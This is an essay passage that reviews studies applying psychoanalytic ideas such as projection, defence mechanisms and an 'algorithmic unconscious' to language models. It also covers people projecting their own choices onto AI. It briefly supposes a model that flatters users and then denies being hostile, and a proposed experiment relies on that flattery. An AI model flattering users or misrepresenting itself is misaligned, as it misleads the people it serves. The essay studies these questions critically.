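In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave seven of the pictures to 15 models, and each model wrote 63 stories. Other models scored the stories on eight dimensions from 1 to 7, where higher scores meant more mature functioning. The stories scored well on understanding why people act as they do, averaging more than 6. They scored lowest on handling aggression, self-esteem and moral conflict, with averages between 4.92 and 5.54.

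These scores are weak evidence of inner conflict. Each story came from a new conversation, so any conflict that ran through them would have to be in the model's weights. A novelist can also write about a violent man without being violent. And developers train models to avoid hostile content, which could lower the scores for aggression. Dzega and colleagues suggest this explanation but acknowledge that their design cannot test it. If they are right, the stories reflect the developers' policies more than the model's unconscious.

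The scores may also be biased, because models sometimes favour text they identify as their own. All four models that scored the stories had also written some of them, and one of the four, GPT-5, received the highest overall score.

Both models and people scored lower on two of the pictures, a figure huddled beside a gun and a silhouette at a window, than on the others. Psychologists associate ambiguous pictures like these with denial and projection. But anyone is likely to tell a darker story about a picture with a gun, so the models could show the same pattern as people without having a defence mechanism.

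Even a valid test of this kind would show only that the storyteller gives certain feelings to characters. To test for relief, researchers would need a comparison like Schimel and colleagues' between people who could attribute anger to someone else and people who could not. They could show a model evidence that it flatters users, then have it judge another chatbot. In some conversations it would judge the chatbot's flattery, and in others its spelling. If activation patterns linked to distress weakened more after the model judged flattery than after it judged spelling, that would be a first sign of something like relief.

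Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, applies the psychoanalytic idea of an unconscious to the technical processes that shape a language model's output but that neither the model nor its users can examine. One example is how a model divides text into tokens. Arabic sentences needed between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many tokens as the same sentences in English, which makes them more expensive to process and leaves less room in the context window.

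Boisnard's concept differs from Freud's, although Boisnard says it is not a psychological metaphor projected onto machines. Freud's patients kept certain thoughts out of awareness because they found them unacceptable, whereas a token count involves no such motive. Boisnard also argues that models erase features of minority dialects unintentionally, but a psychological defence requires a motive.

Boisnard's "algorithmic superego", the rules about acceptable speech that a model acquires in safety training, comes a little closer. In Freud's theory, the superego is the part of the mind that enforces moral standards and makes people feel guilty. Boisnard's analogy has no counterpart to guilt, so it could not explain what a model would gain by denying that it is hostile.

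### People who project onto models

Boisnard distinguishes this "algorithmic unconscious" from Luca Possati's earlier use of the phrase, which mainly concerns how people project their own unconscious onto machines. Such projection by people is not evidence of whether models project.

Good evidence supports a milder version, in which people use themselves as a guide to what an AI system will do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted the choices of AI systems in problems about risk, waiting for money and sharing it. In every problem, they overestimated how closely the AI's choices would match their own. They projected their own choices onto AI 10% to 24% more strongly than onto other people when the choices involved risk, but 25% to 37% less strongly when they involved sharing money.

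The same tendency could affect how people interpret experiments on projection in models. Someone who would be ashamed to have given harmful advice may see shame behind a chatbot's denial, even if the chatbot is only repeating a self-description from its training. Experience with AI may not reduce this tendency much, since the experiment found little sign that more experienced people projected less.
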